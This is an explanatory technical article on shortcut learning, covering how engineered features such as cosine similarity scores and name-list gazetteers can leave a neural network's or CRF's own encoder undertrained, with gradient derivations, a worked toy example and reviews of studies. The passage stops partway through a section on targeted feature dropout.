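# Shortcut learning in neural models: when an engineered feature substitutes for learning the underlying task

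## What it means for an engineered feature to replace learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a rule that works on data like its training data but fails elsewhere. In the best-known cases, a neural network (a program whose adjustable numbers, or weights, are set by training on examples) finds a cue in the data, such as the grass behind the cows in photographs. But designers can also supply the cue. They often compute a number by their own rule, or measure it separately, and give it to the network alongside the unprocessed data to improve its results. If that number predicts the right answers well enough in training, the network can come to depend on it and learn little from everything else.

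### A network that matches questions to answers

For example, a network might be trained to judge whether a candidate sentence answers a question. Its encoder turns the question into a vector u (a list of numbers) and the sentence into a vector v, and a further layer merges the two into a single vector h. The designers also look up ready-made vectors for the same texts, u0 and v0. These are embeddings that an older model produced from a large body of writing, and they stay fixed during training. The designers compute the cosine similarity of u0 and v0, a score of how alike the two texts are, and feed it to the last layer together with h. Each training example is labeled 1 if the sentence answers the question and 0 if it doesn't.

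The network in Severyn and Moschitti's *Modeling Relational Information in Question-Answer Pairs with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) is a real design close to this one. Just before its last layers, it joins the encoded question, the encoded answer, a similarity score and optional hand-built features, such as counts of shared words, into one vector. The similarity score has trainable weights, unlike the fixed cosine above. But Severyn and Moschitti kept the word embeddings fixed, because they had only about 53,000 question-answer pairs and thought tuning the embeddings would take hundreds of thousands.

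A feature is any quantity that a model takes as input. The words of the two texts are raw inputs, the unprocessed data that the network is supposed to learn from. The cosine is an engineered feature. *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling* (Heaton, 2017) uses that term for fields calculated from other fields, such as body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. In driving and robotics, the term needs a wider sense that also covers signals measured by a separate instrument, such as a car's speed.

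The formula for the cosine of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b, the dot product, multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Say the question sits at (3, 4) and a candidate at (4, 3). The dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A candidate at (−4, 3) gets −12 + 12 = 0. The score runs from −1 to 1 and ignores length, which has an awkward consequence. Suppose a text's embedding is just the sum of its words' embeddings. Then a "candidate" that repeats the question twice sits at (6, 8), and its cosine with the question is 50/50 = 1. That is a perfect score for a text that answers nothing.

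The vector h is a representation that the network computes from the raw inputs using learned weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) contrasts early machine learning, where researchers transformed the data by hand before giving it to a model, with modern networks, which form useful representations without anyone specifying them. Supplying a cosine to a modern network brings back some of the older practice. Training cannot change cos(u0, v0), because u0 and v0 are fixed. The answer-selection networks that *Attentive Pooling Networks* (2016) reviews also score a pair by a cosine, but they learn the vectors themselves, so improving the score requires improving the encoder.

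The final layer turns h and the cosine, c for short, into a prediction:

z = w · h + k c + b, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, k is the single weight on the cosine, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the sentence answers the question. Whatever the encoder has learned affects p through w · h.

### Training and distribution shift

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. For a sentence that answers the question, a prediction of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.51. For each small batch of examples, gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the average loss, then moves each weight slightly in that direction.

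The loss is the same whether a predicted probability of 0.9 rests on the cosine similarity alone or on the content of both texts. Because the weight updates shrink as the loss falls, a good cosine feature can leave the encoder too undertrained to do the task alone.

The average training loss is also only a proxy for the loss on the cases the model will handle later. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* classifies the ways those cases can differ from the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of labels changes, and under concept shift, the meaning of the labels changes.

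Covariate shift can make an engineered feature unreliable in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the designers made their wrong answers by pairing questions with random sentences. Random sentences are rarely on the same subject as the question, so in training a high cosine nearly always goes with a right answer. In use, a search engine selects candidates that resemble the question, so almost all of them have a high cosine, whether right or wrong. The relationship between the cosine and the label has changed, even though the same sentences still answer the same questions. This can happen because the cosine leaves out most of the information in the two texts.

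### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test but fails on an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test. An i.i.d. test draws its examples from the same source as the training data, usually by splitting one dataset at random. An o.o.d. test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data.

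Their taxonomy starts with all the rules a model could implement. Most of these fail even on the training data. Of the rules that fit the training data, some fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Others work on those new examples but fail when the data shift, and these are the shortcuts. The intended solution still works after the shift.

A toy experiment shows why the last step needs its own test. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. An i.i.d. test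 can't distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended one.

The rule "say yes if the cosine similarity between the question and the sentence is above 0.8" is a shortcut. It passes on a test set full of random sentences but fails on the candidates a search engine returns. The failure counts against the rule because the underlying task, deciding whether the sentence answers the question, is the same in both places. Flipping every label would change the task and make every rule fail, so that failure would not show which rules are shortcuts.

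Researchers have not settled on this definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list two alternatives. A causal definition counts any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and a robustness definition counts features that small adversarial changes to the input can break. They propose a definition that compares two features at a time. Feature A is a shortcut relative to feature B if the model separates pairs of examples that differ only in A more often than the labels warrant, and by a wider margin than it does for pairs that differ only in B. This definition is precise but very broad. They prove that if a fully correct feature exists, any model that is partly but not perfectly accurate has some shortcut feature relative to that correct feature.

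The test-based definition of Geirhos and colleagues is more useful for engineered features than the causal definition. A car's current speed arguably has a causal effect on what its driver does next, so the causal definition would not count speed as a shortcut, no matter how badly a driving system that depended on it performed.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in language, has a definition that helps pin down "replace". The intended policy chooses an action from the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene. The shortcut policy lets an irrelevant visual cue "substitute for the instruction", so its behaviour follows the cue and hardly varies with what the person asked for. By analogy, the cosine has replaced learning to the degree that the matcher's output changes with c and barely changes when the texts change in ways that alter the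 right answer but not c.

### New information, restated information and accidental correlation

An engineered feature may add information that the raw inputs lack. For example, a speed reading gives a car's speed, which a single frame from the car's camera barely shows. The model will then inevitably depend on the feature to some extent, and its designers want it to.

The cosine is different because anyone with the two texts and the table of embeddings could compute it. By Shannon's standard mathematical account, it therefore adds no information once the texts are there, but it can still help a great deal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) helps explain this by measuring information relative to what an observer with limited computing and modelling power can extract. On that measure, computation can create information.

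Neural networks can have trouble learning even simple formulas. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network to compute the dot product of two vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. A large enough network can represent that function, but with vectors of 128 entries and 128,000 simulated users, the trained network's error was still above 0.02. The researchers considered a difference of 0.01 very significant. Heaton ran a similar check on ten kinds of formula. His network learned logarithms, powers, differences and counts, but failed on ratios and ratios of differences. He did little tuning, so those failures may reflect his settings more than a general limit of networks. His rule of thumb, that a model doesn't need to be given a feature it can work out itself, is still sound.

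Designers supply engineered features because the gain is immediate. On a standard question-answering benchmark, Severyn and Moschitti's network had a mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1) of 0.671 without word-overlap information and 0.746 with overlap counts added near the end of the network. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Convolutional Neural Networks for Answer Selection*, Sequiera, Baruah and colleagues (2017) built a simplified network of the same design that reached 0.740. Ranking the sentences by shared words alone, with rarer words counting for more, reached 0.701. A feature like this can evidently produce most of a benchmark score on its own. That doesn't prove the full network depended on it, because two systems can reach similar scores in different ways.

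The remaining possibility is a feature that correlates with the label only in the training data. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model finds that applicants who wear Oxfords repay their loans and those who wear sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant wears Oxfords but is no more creditworthy than before. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) formalize the condition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part provides information about the target that the core part doesn't, but in deployment it provides no additional information.

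One study trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem, using numerical summaries of the problem that researchers designed. The algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't affect them, but it changes many of the summaries. A model using all 59 summaries had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model using only the summaries that stretching doesn't change had an R² of 0.45 on both.

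Summaries computed from ranks did better still, scoring 0.66 both before and after stretching. Yet when Tanaka and colleagues supplied the rank-based and value-based summaries together, the model scored no more than 0.25 on stretched problems, far worse than with the rank-based summaries alone. Every input was an engineered feature, so the experiment can't show what happens to learning from raw inputs, but it is a clear case of extra features doing harm.

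These descriptions can overlap, because adding and restating describe how a feature relates to the raw inputs, while accidental correlation describes how it relates to the label. For example, the cosine restates the texts, and much of its predictive power may also come from how the wrong answers were chosen.

### When relying on a feature is sensible

Relying on a feature is sensible if the feature will be available when the model is in use and will still predict the label there. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a blue background, which doesn't make something a boat but is useful for prediction as long as the boats in the test data tend to have one.

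Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives a numerical example of this. A simple linear classifier receives two yes-or-no signals. One is stable and agrees with the label 77.5% of the time everywhere. The other agrees 90% of the time in training, but its accuracy can change afterwards. Given enough data, the classifier follows the second signal because it is more accurate in training. That is the correct choice if the signal is still right 85% of the time in use, but if its accuracy drops to 35%, the classifier does worse than a coin toss. The break-even point is 77.5%, the accuracy of the stable signal, and one cannot tell from the trained classifier whether the second signal's accuracy will be above or below that point in use.

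That is a reason to be wary of labelling features harmful based on training alone. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) counts a spurious feature as harmful if it is easier to learn than the features that generalise, and as benign if it is harder. This seems to predict correctly which features a network will pick up, but whether they do harm still depends on how the model is used. An engineered feature that reaches the final layer already computed and needs only one weight is about as easy to learn as a feature can be. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) notes that people use context too, and counts a feature as harmful when it is enough to trigger the prediction without the object being present. The text that repeats its question twice and gets a cosine of 1 is an example.

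A feature can also be available but unreliable, or the reverse. A matcher can always compute the cosine between two texts, but a high cosine may no longer indicate a good match once someone else chooses the candidates. A speed reading may be perfectly accurate until the sensor fails and the reading is no longer available.

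## Why learning from raw inputs slows when a good feature is supplied

When a supplied feature removes most of a network's error early in training, little error remains to train the encoder. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the logistic loss.

### How a good prediction weakens the training signal

The algebra is shorter if the label y is +1 when the sentence answers the question and −1 when it doesn't, instead of 1 and 0. With a as the weight on the cosine and no constant term, the final layer's score is

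z = a c + w · h

and the loss from the previous section becomes

L = log(1 + e^(−yz))

The product yz is the margin. It is positive when the score has the right sign, and it grows as the network becomes more confident. Differentiating the loss gives

∂L/∂z = −y σ(−yz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and the chain rule gives the gradient for each part of the score:

- for a: −y σ(−yz) c
- for w: −y σ(−yz) h
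- for h: −y σ(−yz) w

The last of these is the only training signal that reaches the encoder. The factor σ(−yz) is the probability the network gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2, and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. So an example with a margin of 4 gives the encoder a training signal about 1/28 as strong as it would have at the start, if w is the same.

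This factor depends only on the total score. Gradients become tiny once a network has learned to read both texts, which is harmless, but a large margin from a·c shrinks the gradients in the same way while h is still poor.

### A worked example

Suppose there are ten training pairs, and the designers have rescaled the cosine c to +1 when it is high and −1 when it is low. The text of each pair also contains a clue r that always equals the label. The encoder is a single weight v, so h = v r and the score is a c + w v r. The weights w and v start at 0.1, and a starts at 0. Each update uses all ten pairs and a step size of 1.

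The table compares three runs: one without the cosine, one where the cosine is right for nine pairs out of ten, and one where it is always right. "Encoder" means the product w v, which the encoder adds to the margin.

| Updates | No cosine: encoder | Right 9 in 10: a | Right 9 in 10: encoder | Always right: a | Always right: encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
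| 2 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.23 | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 2.13 | 0.43 |

After ten updates, the network without the cosine gives the right label a probability of 0.95. The network with the always-right cosine gives it 0.93, but that falls to 0.61 if the designers set the cosine to 0, because the encoder contributes only 0.43 to the logit.

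In the run with one misleading cosine, the training signal becomes concentrated on the misleading pair. In the first update, all ten pairs contribute about equally to the encoder's gradient. By the tenth, σ(−yz) is about 0.61 for the misleading pair and 0.08 for each of the others, so that one pair supplies 46% of the gradient. The network still misclassifies it because the encoder's 1.28 doesn't yet outweigh the cosine's 1.47, but one more update corrects the error.

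This toy network can correct the misleading pair only by using the clue. A large network could instead memorise the pair, for example by attaching the right label to a name that occurs in no other pair. That would also remove the loss on the pair, leaving little to push the encoder towards a general rule. Citing earlier work on networks that fit noise, *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) notes that success on the training data, learning the real signal and fitting noise need not progress together.

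### Why the cosine gets ahead

In the first update, the weight on the cosine, a, jumped from 0 to at least 0.40, while the encoder's contribution rose only from 0.01 to 0.02. The gradient for a contains the cosine, which is already computed. The encoder's contribution depends on two small weights, v and w, and the gradient for each contains the other, so each slows the other's growth.

An encoder trained on raw inputs has more to learn, because it must first learn which features to represent. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that a two-layer network can learn certain pattern-recognition problems, and they described the stages. The network first roughly approximates the useful features, then improves them, and only then learns an accurate classifier on top. A model given a cosine as a feature can skip the first two stages.

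Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature that affect whether a network uses it. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data sets with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it no more often than that. They varied availability by making one feature's signal larger (amplification) or by passing a feature through layers of a random network to make it harder to recover (nesting).

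When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. For example, they preferred a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier for the same data would, so they weren't just making sensible use of a second clue. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear ones.

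Hermann and colleagues also studied very wide two-layer networks theoretically. They found that availability has no effect in a linear network, but that a network of ReLUs (units that output zero for any negative input) is always biased towards the more available of two equally predictive features. The ReLU result relies on several approximations, and the bias only appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the experiments seem to be better evidence.

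A cosine joined to the final layer has no nesting, but it is less clear whether it is amplified. It is a single number between −1 and 1, which could be a small signal next to several hundred entries of h, so how the designers scale it probably matters.

### Simplicity bias

Standard training tends to find simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. Researchers had often used this bias to explain why networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can be extreme. The paper defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. A feature with one cut-off between the classes needs one piece, and one whose classes alternate in five bands needs four. By this definition, a rule like "say yes if the cosine is above 0.8" is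 as simple as possible.

One of Shah and colleagues' data sets had a single one-cut feature and 49 five-band features, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled feature values across examples. Shuffling the one-cut feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 five-band features had no effect. When they removed the one-cut feature and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the five-band features and reached 100% accuracy. So the networks were able to learn the harder features but didn't when an easier one was present.

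They also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. When one feature separates the classes with a single cut and another separates them in three bands, and both are perfectly predictive, training makes the weights on the first far larger and barely moves the weights on the second. The theorem describes the network after a fixed number of updates, so it doesn't rule out the second feature catching up later. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition of the bias for such networks, because the earlier demonstrations depended on data sets in which the features were easy to define.

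Shah and colleagues' most relevant result for an imperfect cosine comes from a data set where the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% test accuracy. Networks given all the features relied only on the simple one and reached about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the simple feature alone could produce. They must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that didn't carry over to new examples, as they would if they had memorised them.

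### Why a ready-made cosine is attractive

Designers still have a good reason to supply the cosine, because neural networks have trouble learning a dot product even from a lot of data. Rendle and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 128,000 simulated users and 100 pairs per user. They used 90% of the pairs for training, or about 11.5 million, more than 200 times as many as Severyn and Moschitti had.

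In these experiments, the number of samples needed for an error of ε also grew with the vector length d, roughly as (d/ε)^α with α between 1 and 2. At α = 2, doubling the length or halving the error would take four times as much data. The best theoretical guarantee that Rendle and colleagues knew of was worse, at around d^4/ε² training steps, though this is only an upper bound.

The networks also had an easier task than a text matcher. They received finished vectors, with labels computed from the dot product and some added noise. A text matcher has to learn what the texts mean while learning to compare them, from labels that only indicate whether one sentence answers another.

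In *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering*, Xu, Ruan and colleagues (2021) dispute the wider conclusion that dot products are the better default for recommendation systems. They argue that very large versions of both kinds of model can express similar functions, and that which one generalises better depends on the setting. But that doesn't make a dot product any easier to learn from a small data set. Supplying a cosine saves a great deal of training data, and for the same reason it removes much of the pressure to learn a comparison from the texts.

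### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer feature more slowly.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a formal definition. They describe a network's training data as a set of features, each with a strength s that reflects how strongly the network's output can respond to it. Let z_j* be the network's response to feature j once training has reached its optimum. Feature i starves feature j if

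dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

The main theorem shows that whenever features i and j overlap slightly in the training examples and i is stronger than j, strengthening i further leaves the fully trained network less responsive to j.

This claim is about where training ends, so it is stronger than a claim about speed, but it requires demanding assumptions. There are two classes and two features, the overlap is small, and the loss includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The analysis also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide that its weights barely move and its output is almost a linear function of them.

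That last assumption limits how well the theorem applies here. As Shi and colleagues point out, networks in practice usually aren't large enough for that regime, and a network in it effectively works with fixed features. The theorem therefore shows how existing features compete, whereas an undertrained encoder never formed the right features. The same limit applies to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which derives a condition under which a network learns a frequent and strong spurious feature faster early in training. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) makes a related argument for transformers, the networks behind current language models. It assumes that the loss curves much more steeply in directions that encode syntax than in those that encode meaning, so each update mostly improves syntax.

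The closest theory to the problem in this section is by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained on the logistic loss. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ (the XOR function), so neither number predicts the label alone. The third number matches the label except in a fraction λ of cases. It corresponds to the cosine, although the network receives it among the raw inputs instead of at the final layer.

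In the first phase of training, the weights for both features grow at a similar exponential rate, but the shortcut's weights get ahead because the fixed amount added to them at each step is about √d times as large. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions depend almost entirely on the third number. In the second phase, the margins on the majority of examples become large, so the factor σ(−yz) shrinks exponentially and suppresses the growth of the XOR feature.

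LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions are rare enough (λ must shrink faster than 1/log d), the network learns to classify nearly all ordinary examples correctly and nearly all exceptions incorrectly. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn XOR in the shortcut's absence.

### Undertraining

Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006), in *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, describe how a few highly indicative features can leave the weights on many weaker ones undertrained, even when the weaker ones together are just as informative. They cite an example from Dean Pomerleau's work on self-driving vehicles in the 1990s. A network that had learned to steer along a dirt road swerved from side to side when the vehicle drove back the other way. It had based most of its steering on a ditch, which was always on the right in training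 and was now on the left.

To isolate the effect, Sutton and colleagues used logistic regression, which has no encoder. The label depended on the sum of ten random numbers, so each number was only weakly predictive. An eleventh input was α times that sum plus a little noise, and α set how strong this summary was. They trained on 1,000 examples and then removed the eleventh input at test time. When α was small, removing it made no difference. When α was large, accuracy dropped a lot, although the ten weak inputs still contained all the information needed to predict the label.

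Since all eleven inputs were available from the start, a slow encoder can't be the explanation. The penalty on large weights is probably part of it. Reproducing the sum from the weak inputs takes ten weights of 1, with a total squared size of 10. Using the summary takes a single weight of 1/α, whose square is 0.04 when α = 5. So a solution that uses a strong feature can incur a smaller penalty as well as being faster to learn.

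This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are nearly unbiased, because they measured reliance against the best classifier for the training distribution. Relying on the summary is reasonable on that distribution and does harm only when the summary is missing.

Sutton and colleagues' remedy was feature bagging, which trains separate models on different groups of features and then combines them. On a standard test of finding names in news text, one model with all the features had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 85.45%. Two models, one with features based on letter sequences and the other with lists of names, scored 86.61% when combined. The gain is modest, but their method of combining amounts to averaging the two models' weights, so the single model could have matched it if ordinary training had found those weights. Later work on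 name lists measured the undertraining more directly.

### What could prevent it

Longer training helps in the worked example. With the always-right cosine, the encoder's contribution takes roughly a hundred updates to reach about 3.1, compared with eleven without the cosine. But this encoder has a perfect clue and nothing to memorise. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points arranged as interlocking curves. When they shifted the points slightly so that one coordinate could just separate the classes, the network ignored the other coordinate. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or a different optimiser.

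Ordinary regularisation, which discourages complicated or extreme solutions, doesn't seem to help much either. Shah and colleagues still found extreme simplicity bias when they used weight penalties and dropout, and combining several independently trained networks didn't make them use the complex features. The logistic regression example suggests that a penalty on weights can even favour the strong feature.

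Pezeshki and colleagues propose a different penalty, called spectral decoupling, on the size of the network's score. It discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test, spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. The network trained with the penalty still learned to use colour, but it also learned the shapes. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, as was done for the comparison methods, so the result shows the penalty's potential more than the performance designers could expect in practice.

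This may well not work for a cosine that is always right. In the worked example, the penalty would stop the score from growing once it reached a moderate size. The cosine would get it there first, so the encoder would stop learning even sooner.

A separate loss for the encoder is a more direct fix, because it gives the encoder an error that the strong feature can't reduce. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) supports this with gradient measurements from a model that combined several kinds of data about items. The dominant input quickly reduced the shared error, and the gradient reaching the weaker visual input vanished after an initial spike. Adding an auxiliary loss kept the visual part learning.

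Pretraining should reduce the cosine's early advantage, since w · h is useful from the start. But it doesn't change the factor σ(−yz), so the encoder may still adapt very little to the new task. It also doesn't remove the bias toward available features. Hermann and colleagues found that changing the background's availability affected pretrained networks too, in a task that involved classifying birds against misleading backgrounds.

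The most hopeful case is an encoder that can learn something the cosine lacks. When the cosine is wrong for a fixed share λ of examples, its weight stops growing at some point, and the examples it gets wrong continue to supply a gradient. For a simplified network with one neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long the harder feature takes to overtake the shortcut:

time = log(√g / s) / (2 λ (1 − λ) g), where g = log((1 − λ) / λ)

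and s is the harder feature's starting size. With s = 0.01, the formula gives about 13 units of training time if the shortcut is wrong in 10% of cases, 59 if it is wrong in 1%, and 404 if it is wrong in 0.1%. So a better cosine makes for a much longer wait. Their simulations of full networks also show the XOR feature emerging late when exceptions are common enough.

This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' results, in which networks never learned the perfect features even though the simple one failed on 5% of examples. The tasks differ, but so does the way the training data is supplied. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw fresh examples for every update, so the network can reduce the loss only by learning a general rule, not by memorising exceptions. Shah and colleagues used a fixed training set, as most designers do. Exceptions probably do more to train the encoder when they are too numerous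 or too varied to memorise.

Batch size might matter too. Li and colleagues argue that computing each update from the whole training set favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours features that are strictly correct. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that training in batches can also favour the shortcut, but their proof requires very large batches, so the two results may be compatible.

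Even when the network learned XOR, it kept the shortcut. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut, and both groups contributed to the prediction. Retraining only the final layer could then change how much each group contributed, but it can't recover a feature that the encoder never learned.

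## Name lists in systems that tag names in text

Some of the clearest evidence of undertraining in practical systems comes from name tagging, which means finding the names in a text and labelling each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. Designers often give name-tagging systems gazetteers, which are lists of known names of one type, such as surnames or towns.

### What a list adds

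Many of the names a tagger has to label never occurred in its training data. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) compared four English data sets in *The Utility and Interplay of Gazetteers and Entity Segmentation*. In one set of conversations, 75% of the test names also occurred in the training data. In a set of tweets whose test portion was five years newer than its training portion, only 22% did. A gazetteer with about three million entries contained 79% of the names in those newer tweets.

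For each word, the tagger usually receives an on/off signal for each list, showing whether the word is on it. Unlike the cosine, this engineered feature can add information that the text lacks, such as the fact that Healy is a surname. The surrounding words also provide clues, which the tagger needs when a name is missing from its lists. In "tell Priya that I'm late", the words "tell" and "that" suggest a name in between, whether or not any list contains Priya.

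The two studies that show the effect most clearly didn't use neural networks. They used linear-chain conditional random fields (CRFs), which give a sequence of labels s for a sentence o the probability

p(s | o) = exp( Σ_t Σ_k λ_k f_k(s_(t−1), s_t, o, t) ) / Z(o)

Here t runs over the positions in the sentence. Each f_k is usually a yes/no feature, such as "this word is on the surname list and its label is person", and λ_k is its learned weight. Z(o) makes the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to 1. The features can depend on the previous label as well as the current one, so the model can learn that a first name often precedes a surname.

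A CRF has no encoder, which makes undertraining easier to isolate, and researchers can inspect its weights directly.

### Words that the lists made worse

In *Using Gazetteers in Discriminative Information Extraction*, Smith and Osborne (2006) trained two CRFs on CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark of English news stories. One had 450,345 features describing nearby words, their parts of speech and their spelling. The other also had 8,329 features from seven lists, the longest of which contained 279,195 company names.

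Adding the lists modestly raised the F score on the test set, from 83.97 to 84.70. When Smith and Osborne compared the two models word by word, they found that the lists had corrected the tags on 228 words but introduced errors on 160 others.

Smith and Osborne calculated that a model without those 160 errors would have scored 90.36. That seems too high, since the test set has about 5,600 names and most single-word corrections can fix only one of them. Still, the lists clearly helped more than the first comparison suggested.

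One of the 160 words was "Healy", in a passage containing "about Healy". The correct label was person, and the model without lists got it right, having met Healy as a person in training. But Healy was on both the surname list and the place list, and the second model labelled it a place. Smith and Osborne report three of the weights involved:

- on the place list, label is place: 4.20
- on the surname list, label is person: 1.96
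- the word is "Healy", label is person: 0.25

The two weights for "person" add up to 2.21, which is 1.99 less than the weight for "place". With these three features alone, the model would assign "place" about 7.3 (e^1.99) times the probability of "person". Other features also contributed to the decision, but not enough to reverse it.

In the Healy error, the wrong list may simply have outweighed conflicting evidence. The "Chanderpaul" error is better evidence of undertraining. The model with lists missed the name in a passage containing "Chanderpaul was", but the model without lists labelled it a person. No word in the sentence was on any list, so the lists could have caused the error only by changing the weights that the other features learned in training.

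Smith and Osborne don't say how many of the 160 errors resembled each example, so the proportions of the two kinds are unknown. They trained the CRF with a penalty on large weights, which gives this kind of model a single best solution, so training for longer would not have restored the weak weights.

### Training the list features separately

An obvious remedy is to penalise large weights on the list features more heavily than other weights. Smith and Osborne set the penalty with a variance, where a smaller variance means a heavier penalty. With a variance of 45 for every feature, the F score on their development data was 90.40. Using separate variances for list features and other features gave scores between 90.30 and 90.41, which is no real improvement. But they report only variances between 40 and 50, so a much heavier penalty on the list features might still have an effect.

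What worked was training the list features in a model of their own, with only some basic features for support. The other model never saw the lists, so it had to learn from the words. Smith and Osborne then combined the two with a logarithmic opinion pool:

p_pool(s | o) = (1 / Z_pool(o)) Π_α p_α(s | o)^(w_α), with w_α ≥ 0 and Σ_α w_α = 1

Each p_α is the probability from one model, w_α is that model's weight, and Z_pool(o) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. They chose the weights using development data, and in their best system the list model had a weight of 0.39 and the other model 0.61.

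Suppose the list model gives "place" a probability of 0.8 and "person" 0.2, while the other model gives the reverse. The odds of "person" against "place" in the pool are (0.8/0.2)^(0.61 − 0.39), or about 1.36, so the pool gives "person" a probability of 0.58. The list lowers the probability of "person" from the other model's 0.8, but "person" is still the more likely tag.

This system scored 85.98 on the test set. The lists added 2.01 points when trained separately, compared with 0.73 when trained together with everything else. A similar pool, which scored 85.59, corrected 305 words instead of 228 and made 114 worse instead of 160.

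Pooling two models can improve accuracy by itself, but here the gain depended on keeping the two models' features separate. As Smith and Osborne moved more ordinary features into the list model, the pool's score fell to between 84.59 and 84.92, about the same as the jointly trained model's. The pool is a CRF, so joint training could in principle have matched it. The same is true of feature bagging, which Sutton and colleagues developed independently in the same year.

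Other kinds of features can cause the same problem. Smith and Osborne also separated out 500 "loner" features, which tend to occur alongside few others in the training data. Pooling a model based on these with a model based on the rest gave a score of 85.80. They chose loner features because, as with list features, the model relies heavily on them to explain the examples in which they occur. Rare but decisive features of any kind may therefore need the same treatment.

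### More complete dictionaries and unseen places

Xu and Sarikaya (2014), in *Targeted Feature Dropout for Robust Slot Filling in Natural Language Understanding*, varied the strength of the list feature by simulating dictionaries that covered between 0% and 100% of the places in their data. They trained a CRF on about 20,000 spoken requests to label the useful parts of each request, such as the place in a question about the weather.

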